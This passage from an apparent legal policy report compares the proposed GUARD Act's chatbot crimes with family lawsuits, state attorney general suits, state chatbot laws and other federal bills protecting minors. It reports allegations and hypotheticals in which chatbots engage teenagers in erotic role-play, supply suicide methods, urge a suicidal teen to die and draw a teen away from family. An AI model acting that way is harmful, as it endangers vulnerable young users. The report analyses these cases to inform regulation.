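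In April 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to pause a suit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT had fed a mentally ill man's delusions before a murder-suicide. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for a similar one in state court, but Seeborg refused because the state case might not resolve every issue, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

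State attorneys general have a different legal route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples include the age ratings of 12 and 13 and over that OpenAI gave its app. The suits also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

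These are largely consumer protection claims, so the states can focus on what OpenAI told parents instead of proving what caused a particular child's death. State consumer laws commonly let an attorney general seek civil penalties for deception without identifying an injured customer.

The states have more of a record against social media companies. Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the October claims against OpenAI resemble those Meta had just resolved. In March, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts suggest that juries will accept claims about how an online service treats children. They are weaker evidence about chatbot lawsuits, which more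 often depend on the words of a particular conversation.

### What section 91 would require instead

The table compares the two main claims in the family suits with a prosecution under section 91.

| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Section 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person or family | The injured person or family | Federal prosecutors |
| Fault | Lack of reasonable care | None, if the product was defective | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
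| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Injury to a child | Required | Required | Not required by the text |
| What must have caused the injury | The company's carelessness | The product's defect | Nothing, since no injury is required |
| Financial result | Damages, and sometimes punitive damages | Damages, and sometimes punitive damages | A fine of up to $250,000 per offense, or more based on gain or loss |

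Compared with a family bringing a civil suit, prosecutors under Section 91 must prove more about fault and meet a higher standard of proof, but they have to prove less about injury and causation. A company commits the sexual-content offense if its managers know that its chatbot describes sexual acts erotically to 15-year-olds, even if none of the teenagers suffers harm that a doctor could identify. Without such harm, a family would have little chance of recovering damages. If instead a company's careless design contributes to a teenager's suicide and nobody at the company suspected the danger, the parents may win a large award, but prosecutors have no case under Section 91.

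The allegations in *Garcia* and *Raine* would have been difficult to fit into the new offenses, even if the bill had been law at the time. Many of the romantic exchanges in *Garcia* would fall outside section 91(b), because its list of sexual acts does not include kissing. In the last exchange, the character encouraged Sewell to come to it but did not mention death. A criminal jury would have to decide whether a reasonable teenager in his position would have understood this as a request to die. A civil jury could have considered the whole relationship, including the lack of age checks and the characters' claims to be human.

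Section 91(c) does not mention assistance, so providing information about suicide methods, as *Raine* alleges ChatGPT did, is not clearly solicitation or inducement. Prosecutors would have to rely on the replies that allegedly validated Adam's despair and drew him away from his family. OpenAI's alleged changes to ChatGPT's instructions might help prove what its managers knew, but only if someone at the company had realized that ChatGPT might solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves. An instruction to keep talking to a suicidal user could reflect indifference to that danger or a belief that a refusal would leave the user alone.

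Section 91 might help families even though it gives them no right to sue. In many states, a plaintiff can use the violation of a safety statute to show that the defendant was negligent, a doctrine called negligence per se. Garcia based such a claim on a Florida law that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online when the defendant knows, or should know, that a viewer is under 16. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations simulated sexual activity. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the California suits make the same kind of claim using the state's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

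A family could try the same with section 91 and would have to meet only the civil standard of proof. But it would still need to prove knowledge or recklessness, which an ordinary negligence claim doesn't require. Some courts also hesitate to let plaintiffs base a state claim on a federal statute when Congress has not given them a right to sue under it.

### Whether lawsuits already deter companies

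A provider deciding whether to spend money on safety must consider damages far above the bill's $250,000 fine. On that view, a new crime would add little except the cost of defending prosecutions. Companies have also changed their products after families sued. OpenAI published plans to improve its safeguards on the day the Raines filed their case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use of ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress.

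Character.AI went further and announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and one day after Hawley filed the GUARD Act. The lawsuits alone do not explain the decision, because the company also faced regulators and bad publicity. The bill's filing is unlikely to have prompted it, because a company does not usually redesign its main product in a day.

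A later case suggests that lawsuits are an incomplete deterrent. If the Habib family's allegations are true, ChatGPT was still handling a suicidal minor's messages badly eight months after the Raines sued. But those allegations do not necessarily describe conduct that section 91 prohibits, so they support stronger safeguards more clearly than this criminal offense.

Civil liability deters best when an injury is severe and a lawyer can trace it to the product. A single erotic conversation that upsets a teenager usually cannot justify years of litigation over internal documents the way a death can, even if thousands of other teenagers have the same experience. Insurance can also reduce the effect of a negligence award, although it generally does not cover criminal fines.

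Civil suits may also deter too much. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability could discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm. He thinks courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences. California's risk-benefit test partly addresses this concern by letting a company present evidence of its product's benefits, but jurors will still hear much more about the child who died than about users who may have received helpful advice. McGinnis's objection applies less to Section 91, because a provider that neither knows nor suspects what its chatbot is doing commits no crime.

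### Settlements, arbitration and delay

Supporters of a criminal law can point out that civil suits often end without a public finding on liability. *Garcia* settled without a verdict, and because the terms are undisclosed, other companies cannot see what the case cost. But criminal cases also usually end in agreements. A guilty plea requires a defendant to admit in open court to facts that establish its guilt, but federal prosecutors often resolve corporate cases through agreements that avoid a conviction.

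Arbitration clauses can keep a case out of court. Users who accept one agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and the proceedings are usually confidential. One mother told the Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to send her family's case to arbitration. The company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which she said limited its liability to $100.

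Most states allow minors to cancel their contracts, and Garcia canceled any contract between her son and the defendants. That may not keep the case in court if the arbitration clause also lets the arbitrator decide whether the agreement is enforceable. In a 2021 case about a data breach at the sneaker marketplace StockX, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that an arbitrator had to decide whether users could escape their agreements because they were minors.

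Parents who never accepted the terms may also have to arbitrate. In *Laizure v. Avante at Leesburg* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court held that a nursing home patient's arbitration agreement bound the relatives who sued over his death. California courts generally treat a wrongful death claim as belonging to the relatives, so whether parents must arbitrate can depend on where they sue.

An arbitration clause binds neither prosecutors nor state attorneys general. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to sue an employer on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not agreed to. The nine states suing OpenAI can rely on the same principle. Arbitration clauses are therefore a good reason for public enforcement, but not for criminal enforcement in particular.

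The lawsuits are also slow. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the California court had not decided whether product liability law applied to ChatGPT. A family may wait years for a trial to learn what a company's managers knew, while the product keeps changing.

A prosecution might not be faster. Investigators would have to obtain chat logs and internal messages before they could bring a charge. Federal law normally requires a trial within 70 days of a charge, but that rule does not apply to infractions, and both offenses in section 91 are infractions. A criminal case could even delay a family's lawsuit, because judges sometimes pause a civil suit until a related prosecution ends.

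The remaining gap is narrower than settlements or arbitration clauses suggest. It is mainly cases where managers knew or suspected that their chatbot was doing something section 91 prohibits, but no family can prove a compensable injury. State attorneys general can pursue some of those companies for misleading parents about safety. If a company made no misleading safety claims, a state would have to argue that exposing minors to the chatbot was itself an unfair business practice, or rely on a law specific to chatbots.

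## State chatbot laws already in force

By early December 2026, New York, California, Texas and New Hampshire had chatbot laws in force on self-harm, sexual content or both. State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most of the laws that passed require safeguards and impose only civil liability, but New Hampshire has created a criminal offense.

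### California's duties toward users and known minors

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks before Hawley filed the GUARD Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what the software can do, Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot Laws* (2026), expect the law to cover many general-purpose chatbots. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some game characters and voice assistants.

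The California law's main duty covers users of every age. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, or they may not let a companion chatbot engage with users. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. A provider whose chatbot never mentions a crisis line might break California law without committing the crime in section 91(c).

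SB 243 gives operators three more duties when they know a user is a minor. They must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, and by default must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from generating sexually explicit images or telling the minor outright to take part in sexually explicit conduct.

That last duty is narrower than the ban on sexual content described in press summaries. SB 243 probably does not cover a chatbot that writes an explicit story for a 15-year-old, because the chatbot has produced no images and has not told the teenager to do anything. Section 91(b) does cover such a story if the description is erotic and the provider has the required mental state.

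California also requires the operator to know that the particular user is a minor, whereas section 91 concerns what the chatbot does with minors in general. An operator in California therefore has some reason not to ask users their ages. A separate California law on app stores should weaken that incentive. Eichen and Leong explain that once a store passes a user's age information to a developer, the developer will count as having actual knowledge of it.

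Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum and the fees make it more practical to sue over a conversation that upset a child but led to no medical bills. The law does not specify whether a violation means a message, a conversation or a missing protocol, so total damages could be hard to predict.

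SB 243 does not name a public enforcer, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact. These include California's unfair competition law, which lets the attorney general and some local prosecutors seek civil penalties for almost any unlawful business practice.

Newsom signed more children's online safety laws on 10 September 2026. They limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and penalize technology companies that harm children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*).

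### Texas requires proof of a harmful aim

Texas's HB 149, also in force since 1 January 2026, covers people who develop or deploy AI systems of any kind. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) bars them from doing so in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit self-harm, hurt another person or engage in crime. The law protects adults as well as children, and it includes the verb "encourage", which the Senate committee removed from the GUARD Act. But it requires intent, and few companies want their users to hurt themselves. A provider that knows its chatbot urges suicide and leaves it online out of indifference has probably not violated HB 149.

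The provision on sexual conversations protects different people than section 91(b) does. It forbids intentionally developing or distributing a system that describes or simulates sexual conduct in text while imitating a child. A chatbot could violate it by playing a 12-year-old for an adult user, but not by playing an adult seducer for a 12-year-old user.

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix, the attorney general cannot sue over it. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court finds curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it finds incurable. A continuing violation can cost $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

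HB 149 also has a defense for companies that discover a violation through their own testing, including tests in which staff try to make the system misbehave. Section 91 has no such defense. The Texas defense fits awkwardly with the rest of the law because violations depend on the company's intent, which a company would rarely need a test to discover. The clause does not mention fixing the violation, so read literally, it also protects a company that finds one and does nothing.

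### New York's crisis protocol

New York's law is the oldest of the four, in force since 5 November 2025. It requires AI companion operators to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service (New York Senate, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues.

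The law defines a companion narrowly, as a system that must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that waits for the user to raise a personal subject may therefore not be covered, even if many people confide in it.

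The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation without proving what anyone at the company knew, and the money goes into a state suicide prevention fund. As enacted in 2025, the law had no special rules for minors or sexual content. By July 2026 the legislature had passed an expansion that would require operators to confirm that users are adults before offering them a broad set of companion features, including flattery. The expansion was then awaiting the governor's signature, according to Eichen and Leong.

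### Three designs from 2026

Eichen and Leong count eleven states that had passed chatbot-specific laws by June 2026, excluding the Texas and New Hampshire laws. Hawaii's bill was awaiting signature. Most of the 2026 laws take effect in 2027. The start date is 1 January in Connecticut, Colorado, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, and 1 July in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

Colorado's HB 1263 has one of the broadest definitions of a chatbot. It covers any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it is a companion chatbot. Operators must use a commercially reasonable or generally accepted method to estimate or obtain every user's age, so they no longer benefit from not asking for it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each output counts as a separate violation.

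Georgia is stricter about sexual material. Operators must confirm that a user is not a minor before giving access to any feature that can generate sexually explicit content. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each knowing violation, and violations are counted by day and by affected user. Georgia also requires parental controls, including a way to turn off features that simulate a relationship.

Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes two such laws. One of them, Washington's HB 2225, protects minors from "suggestive dialogue" as well as explicit content. That could cover flirting and innuendo, which section 91(b) leaves out. The attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and a judge may triple their damages within a $25,000 cap.

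Colorado and Georgia specify what counts as one violation, which section 91 leaves open. Suppose again that 40 minors each have 25 forbidden conversations because the provider failed to take the required measures, but that each minor's conversations now take place on 25 different days and contain one forbidden output each. Colorado's penalty would be $5 million, and Georgia's could reach $10 million if the violations were knowing. Nebraska caps civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. Under section 91, the maximum would be $250,000 if courts treated the release of the chatbot as a single offense.

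### New Hampshire's crime and Tennessee's abandoned felony

New Hampshire made it a crime in 2025 for chatbot providers to direct certain communications to children. Governor Kelly Ayotte signed *House Bill 143* (2025) on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It extends the existing crime of endangering a child's welfare to owners and operators of online services, including AI chat programs whose sole purpose is open-ended conversation. The listed harms are sexually explicit conduct, making sexual images, illegal use of drugs or alcohol, self-harm or suicide, and violent crime.

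The offense is much harder to prove than a violation of section 91. When directing a communication to a child, the operator must know that the communication "is made with the intent" to facilitate, encourage or solicit one of those acts imminently. The statute does not specify whose intent matters. A chatbot's intent cannot count, and usually no employee directs an individual reply. The crime therefore seems to require that someone at the company set the chatbot up to push children toward harm. The ABA Journal omits this requirement when it describes the law as making it child endangerment "for a chatbot" to encourage the listed acts.

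A violation of New Hampshire's law is a misdemeanor. If the state charges it as a class A misdemeanor, an individual can go to jail for up to a year, whereas section 91 allows no jail time. But a company could raise Section 230 as a defense against a New Hampshire prosecution, which it could not do against a federal one. The state crime also exempts chat programs that are part of a video game or streaming service.

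The civil part of HB 143 gives the attorney general "the sole right of action," although the bill's title provides for a private right of action. Operators are liable to the child or parent for at least $1,000 per violation, so families can apparently receive damages but not sue for them. The attorney general must give the company 90 days to fix the problem before suing.

Tennessee considered a far harsher bill, state senator Becky Massey's SB 1493, which would have made it a class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage or support suicide or criminal homicide. Class A felonies in Tennessee include second-degree murder and carry sentences of 15 to 60 years. The same penalty would have applied to knowingly training AI for ordinary chatbot behavior, including providing emotional support through open-ended conversations and simulating a human being. According to the bill's text in PPC Land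 (2026), training included developing a language model knowing it would be used to teach the AI. Injured people could have claimed $150,000 without proving their losses.

The felony did not become law. On 23 April 2026 the state senate replaced the whole bill with an advisory council, and the house then replaced the council with a study. The summary in the Tennessee Senate's *SB 1493* (2026) can mislead because it still opens with the felony and marks the bill as enacted. The enacted law, Public Chapter 1066, requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, to report by 31 January 2027. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) records that the legislature also turned a second bill into a study. That bill would have denied minors access to any chatbot that "could" encourage self-harm, a standard close to the "poses a risk" wording that the U.S.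 Senate committee discarded. Tennessee did pass a ban on chatbots that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Forbidden output or required safeguard | Mental state | Penalty or damages | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion platforms | Suicide protocol for all users; measures against sexual images and sexual urging for minors | None for the protocol; knowledge of the user's age for the minors' rules | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured people |
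| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | No system aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime; no sexual chat imitating a child | Intent | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation; up to $40,000 a day if it continues | State attorney general |
| New York companion law (2025) | Operators of AI companions | Suicide protocol and "not a human" notices | None | Up to $15,000 a day | State attorney general |
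| Colorado HB 1263 | Operators of public conversational AI | Self-harm protocol, age estimation, measures against sexual content for minors | For the minors' rules, knowledge or reasonable certainty of age | $5,000 per output | State attorney general |
| Georgia | Operators of companions | Self-harm protocol; age check before sexual features | For the minors' rules, actual or constructive knowledge of age | $10,000 per knowing violation, by user and day | State attorney general |
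| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companions | Self-harm protocol; measures against explicit and suggestive content for minors | For most minors' rules, knowledge of age | Up to $7,500 per violation, or private damages | State attorney general and injured people |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Operators of AI chat services | No communication intended to get a child to do a listed harmful act imminently | Knowledge of that intent | Misdemeanor; damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors; attorney general for damages |
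| GUARD Act, section 91 | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available | No chatbot that does the listed sexual or self-harm acts with minors | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $250,000 per offense | Federal prosecutors |

"Constructive knowledge" in the Georgia row means that the operator should have known, even if it did not.

### Requiring a safeguard or punishing an outcome

New York's law and the suicide provisions of SB 243 require operators to have a crisis protocol. An operator without one has broken the law even if none of its users has ever been suicidal. A provider violates Section 91 only if its chatbot actually does something forbidden with minors and someone at the provider knows or suspects it.

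A required safeguard is easier to enforce before anyone is hurt, because an investigator can type a suicidal message into an app and see whether a crisis line appears. The state does not need internal emails to prove what the company knew. A company also gains nothing by not testing its product, since not knowing that a protocol is missing is no defense.

A company may be able to satisfy such a law with a bad safeguard. New York requires only "reasonable efforts", and neither New York nor California sets a success rate. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk even when given safety instructions. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which Eichen and Leong think rules out simple keyword filters. But a company could use such a method and still run a chatbot that sometimes urges teenagers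 to kill themselves.

Section 91 would apply to that company once its managers learned of the problem. It lets the provider choose its safeguards, which may suit a technology that changes every few months, but it does not protect the first children affected. The state laws could also make federal cases slightly easier to prove. California's annual reports will record how often each operator referred users to crisis services, so a company could hardly claim that it did not know suicidal people used its product. The reports will not show how many of those users were minors or what the chatbot told them.

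### One teenager in California and Texas

Suppose a 15-year-old enters her birth date when she joins a companion app. For a month the chatbot, playing an adult, engages her in erotic role-play that describes listed sexual acts in text. One night she writes that she wants to die, and the chatbot tells her to do it. She is not physically hurt, and she goes to her mother, who finds her a therapist. The company has no suicide protocol. Its safety staff had reported that the chatbot did both things with teenagers, but managers didn't change the app because they wanted to avoid losing subscribers.

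In California, the girl could sue with her mother acting for her. The missing protocol violates SB 243, regardless of what the managers knew. Missing break reminders would also violate it, because her birth date makes it hard for the company to deny knowing her age. She would have to show that a violation injured her, and would recover the cost of therapy or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The role-play probably wouldn't count as a further violation, since the chatbot produced no images and never directly told her to engage in sexual conduct.

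If the family lived in Texas, HB 149 would probably not apply. The managers wanted subscription revenue and did not aim to encourage self-harm, and the chatbot was not imitating a child. The family could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

Under the GUARD Act, federal prosecutors could charge both offenses in either state. The managers knew that the chatbot erotically described sexual acts to minors and solicited suicide, so the company could face two fines of up to $250,000. The Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty because a typed birth date is not an adequate age check. The family would receive no share of the fines, though a judge might order restitution for the therapy.

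If nobody at the company had noticed or suspected either behavior, it would have committed no crime under section 91, but the California claim over the missing protocol would be just as strong.

### State laws "at least as protective" as the Act

Under Section 7(e), the GUARD Act does not "prohibit or otherwise affect the enforcement" of a state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act. The Reason Foundation reads this as a federal minimum that states can exceed, and objects that developers could face many competing sets of rules. It prefers a single national standard, which some rival federal bills would impose.

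The clause protects stricter state laws but does not address weaker ones, and no provision in the U.S. Senate text expressly overrides any state law. Duball describes the clause as letting states apply their own laws "if" they are at least as protective, which goes further than the text because it might suggest that the others would lapse. A company could argue that Congress would have had no reason to protect some state laws unless the rest were to fall. However, courts usually presume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress clearly intended it to, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug-label case.

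A weaker state law would then be invalid only if it conflicted with the Act, either because a company could not obey both or because the state law obstructed Congress's goals. Most weaker laws would remain valid. For example, California allows a 15-year-old to use a companion chatbot with a reminder every three hours. The GUARD Act would bar her from using it, but a company could obey both laws by excluding her. If it did, California's rules for known minors would matter mainly for chatbots that are companions under SB 243 but not under the federal definition.

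It is also unclear how a court would compare the GUARD Act with a state law that is stronger in some respects and weaker in others. SB 243 protects users less because it has no age checks and lets minors use companions, but it protects them more by requiring a crisis protocol and letting them sue. A judge might compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Comparing individual provisions would easily save the crisis protocol, because the federal bill has no equivalent. Texas's HB 149 is weaker for children because it requires intent, but it also protects adults, whom section 91 does not cover, and the federal bill's clause on state law refers to "users" without mentioning age. The Attorney General probably could not settle these questions by regulation, because the bill's rulemaking power covers its civil duties and section 91, not the clause on state law.

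The phrase "State law or regulation" might not cover families' negligence suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court read similar words in a federal boating law to mean statutes and regulations, not the judge-made law behind injury suits. That reading helped an injured person's family because the boating clause overrode state law. The GUARD Act's clause protects state law, so the same reading would leave negligence suits outside its protection, although the ordinary presumption against overriding state law would still favor them.

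### Enforcement and court challenges by late 2026

No enforcement action under the California, Texas, New York or New Hampshire laws appears to have been reported by early December 2026, nor any suit to strike one down. The best-known state cases rely on older statutes. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls Florida's suit against OpenAI a likely "playbook" for other plaintiffs, but Florida is not on Eichen and Leong's list. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed chatbot laws but cannot use them until July 2027. Arizona has no such law because its governor vetoed a similar bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

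Technology companies have concentrated their challenges on social media laws. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), the group's own announcement, reports that it sued the state on 13 November 2026 over a statute that requires websites to display state-written warnings. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) also reports a challenge to New York's SAFE for Kids Act, another social media law. A ruling against the warnings might encourage chatbot companies to challenge the notices that New York makes them repeat every three hours. The state would answer that those notices simply state the fact that users are talking to software.

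The federal government could also challenge these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force as part of an effort to curb state regulation of AI. The order's exception for child safety protections, which TACIR notes, applies to the federal legislation the order asks officials to propose and doesn't limit the suits the task force may bring.

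The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that companies are complying. In three of the four states, the laws had been in force for less than a year, and the attorneys general of Texas and New Hampshire must give notice before they can sue. A company that fixes its chatbot within the notice period may never appear in a court record.

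## Other federal bills and the liability they would create

Congress is considering at least five other proposals on how chatbots treat minors. The House passed one in June 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved two in August, and two more were pending in the Senate. They set rules for companies and make the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, the main supervisor. None creates a crime like the two in section 91.

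### The House package

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. The package combines many bills on children's online safety. The part on chatbots is the SAFE Bots Act, by the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin.

According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, the version a House committee approved in March would require providers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system and to advise minors to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting. It would also bar chatbots from posing as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. None of these requirements would prohibit a chatbot from writing erotica for a 14-year-old or urging a teenager to commit suicide.

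A summary from the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026), whose committee assembled the package, describes the chatbot rules as covering platforms that "knowingly" interact with minors. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the version that passed also applies if the provider "should have known" that a user was a minor. A court would probably take that to include anything a reasonably diligent company would have learned, which is close to a negligence standard. A provider that never suspected it had young users could therefore violate the House rules, but it could not commit either crime in section 91.

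The package has stalled in the Senate for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington urged the House to reject it. Their main complaint was that it weakened the Kids Online Safety Act by removing a duty to design online platforms with reasonable care for minors.

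### The Commerce Committee's two chatbot bills

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote. It also approved a study of AI toys and the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced the *CHATBOT Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April. As filed, it would require a family account for any user the provider knows is under 13, and a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 17. Through a family account, a parent could set time limits, turn off notifications and read a full record of the child's conversations. Teenagers without a family account would get the most protective settings. *Hawley's AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the bill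 as limiting chatbots for children under 13 "rather than 18", but omits the consent rule for teenagers.

These duties depend on what the provider knows about a user's age. Knowledge includes what is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", judged partly by what a reasonable and prudent person would have known. The bill expressly does not require providers to verify users' ages or collect new data about age. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that adults would have to hand over identifying information anyway. The objection has some force because a company that can be liable for missing signs of a user's age may decide it is safer to check everyone.

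The bill as filed covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. Meta's chatbots on Instagram might therefore fall outside it, although they prompted much of the senators' concern.

The committee's version goes further on content and would require reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Those rules only partly overlap with section 91. A chatbot that explains a suicide method without urging its use would probably fall under the CHATBOT Act but might not "solicit" or "induce" under section 91(c). An erotic story that is not obscene could violate section 91(b) but would not fall under the CHATBOT Act's obscenity rule.

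Senator Edward Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) uses the same definition of knowledge but deals mainly with data and design. Providers could not advertise to known minors, profile them or use their data to train models, and would have to remove features such as usage rewards and typing bubbles. A chatbot could use a minor's personal data only within a session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. Parents could extend a session to a maximum of 30 days.

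The memory limit also has a safety purpose. According to the bill's findings, long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, so clearing its memory every few days might make it less likely to start giving harmful replies. The limit would not help a teenager who receives a harmful reply on the first day.

### Recklessness without a crime in the SAFE KIDS Act

The closest civil counterpart to section 91 is the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced in June. It would forbid providers to "knowingly or recklessly" make available to a child a chatbot that generates certain content. Section 91 requires the same mental state, but the *SAFE KIDS Act* makes it part of a regulatory duty and covers a much longer list of forbidden content.

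The list includes content that "encourages or promotes" suicide or self-harm, two verbs that the Judiciary Committee removed from the GUARD Act. It also includes promoting eating disorders, which section 91(c) probably does not cover. A separate rule covers chatbots that encourage a child to withhold information from a parent, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. For sexual content, the bill uses the federal definition of sexually explicit conduct but excludes educational and health material. A chatbot could therefore explain contraception without a court having to interpret the word "erotically".

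Some items are very broad. The ban on content with "graphic violence" has no exception for literature or history, so a chatbot that described a battle in detail for a school essay might break it. The bill also treats every user as a child until the provider establishes, through age-estimation software or a signal from an app store or operating system, that the user is an adult. If the software mistook an adult for a teenager, that adult would get the restricted version.

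Providers would have to assess the risks to children before release, before any major update and once a year, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the bill also requires annual independent audits. These duties would largely remove small developers' incentive under section 91 to avoid testing, because failing to test would be a violation. If Congress passed both bills, though, prosecutors could use a company's mandatory risk assessment as evidence of recklessness.

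### Reasonable measures in the CHAT Act 2.0

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July. It would require providers of companion chatbots to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbots from encouraging or normalizing self-harm and from having sexually explicit exchanges or simulating romance with minors. This duty has no mental-state requirement, so a company that took no precautions because it never thought about the danger would violate it.

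"Normalizing" is broader than any word in section 91(c). It would plausibly cover a chatbot that tells a despairing teenager that wanting to die makes sense, and section 91(c) probably would not.

The bill sorts companion chatbots into three tiers. Tutoring chatbots would have the lightest duties. Chatbots that offer friendship could not remember earlier conversations with a minor, and their providers would have to notify a parent if the minor expressed suicidal thoughts. Minors could use therapy chatbots only under a licensed professional's supervision.

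The bill's definition of a companion excludes "productivity, research, or analytical" chatbots, so the provider of a general-purpose assistant could argue that the bill does not apply. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes "age verification measures", but the bill requires only an "age assurance" that includes the user's age and date of birth, and a typed answer might be enough. The bill also takes its definition of sexual content from the part of federal law written for computer-generated images, a definition that the GUARD Act's sponsors dropped. A provider could argue that a purely written exchange does not meet it.

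### What a violation would cost

The House package, both Commerce Committee bills and the CHAT Act 2.0 treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This describes the CHATBOT Act as filed. The FTC ordinarily cannot seek civil penalties for a company's first unfair or deceptive act unless a rule already prohibits it. These bills would let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation.

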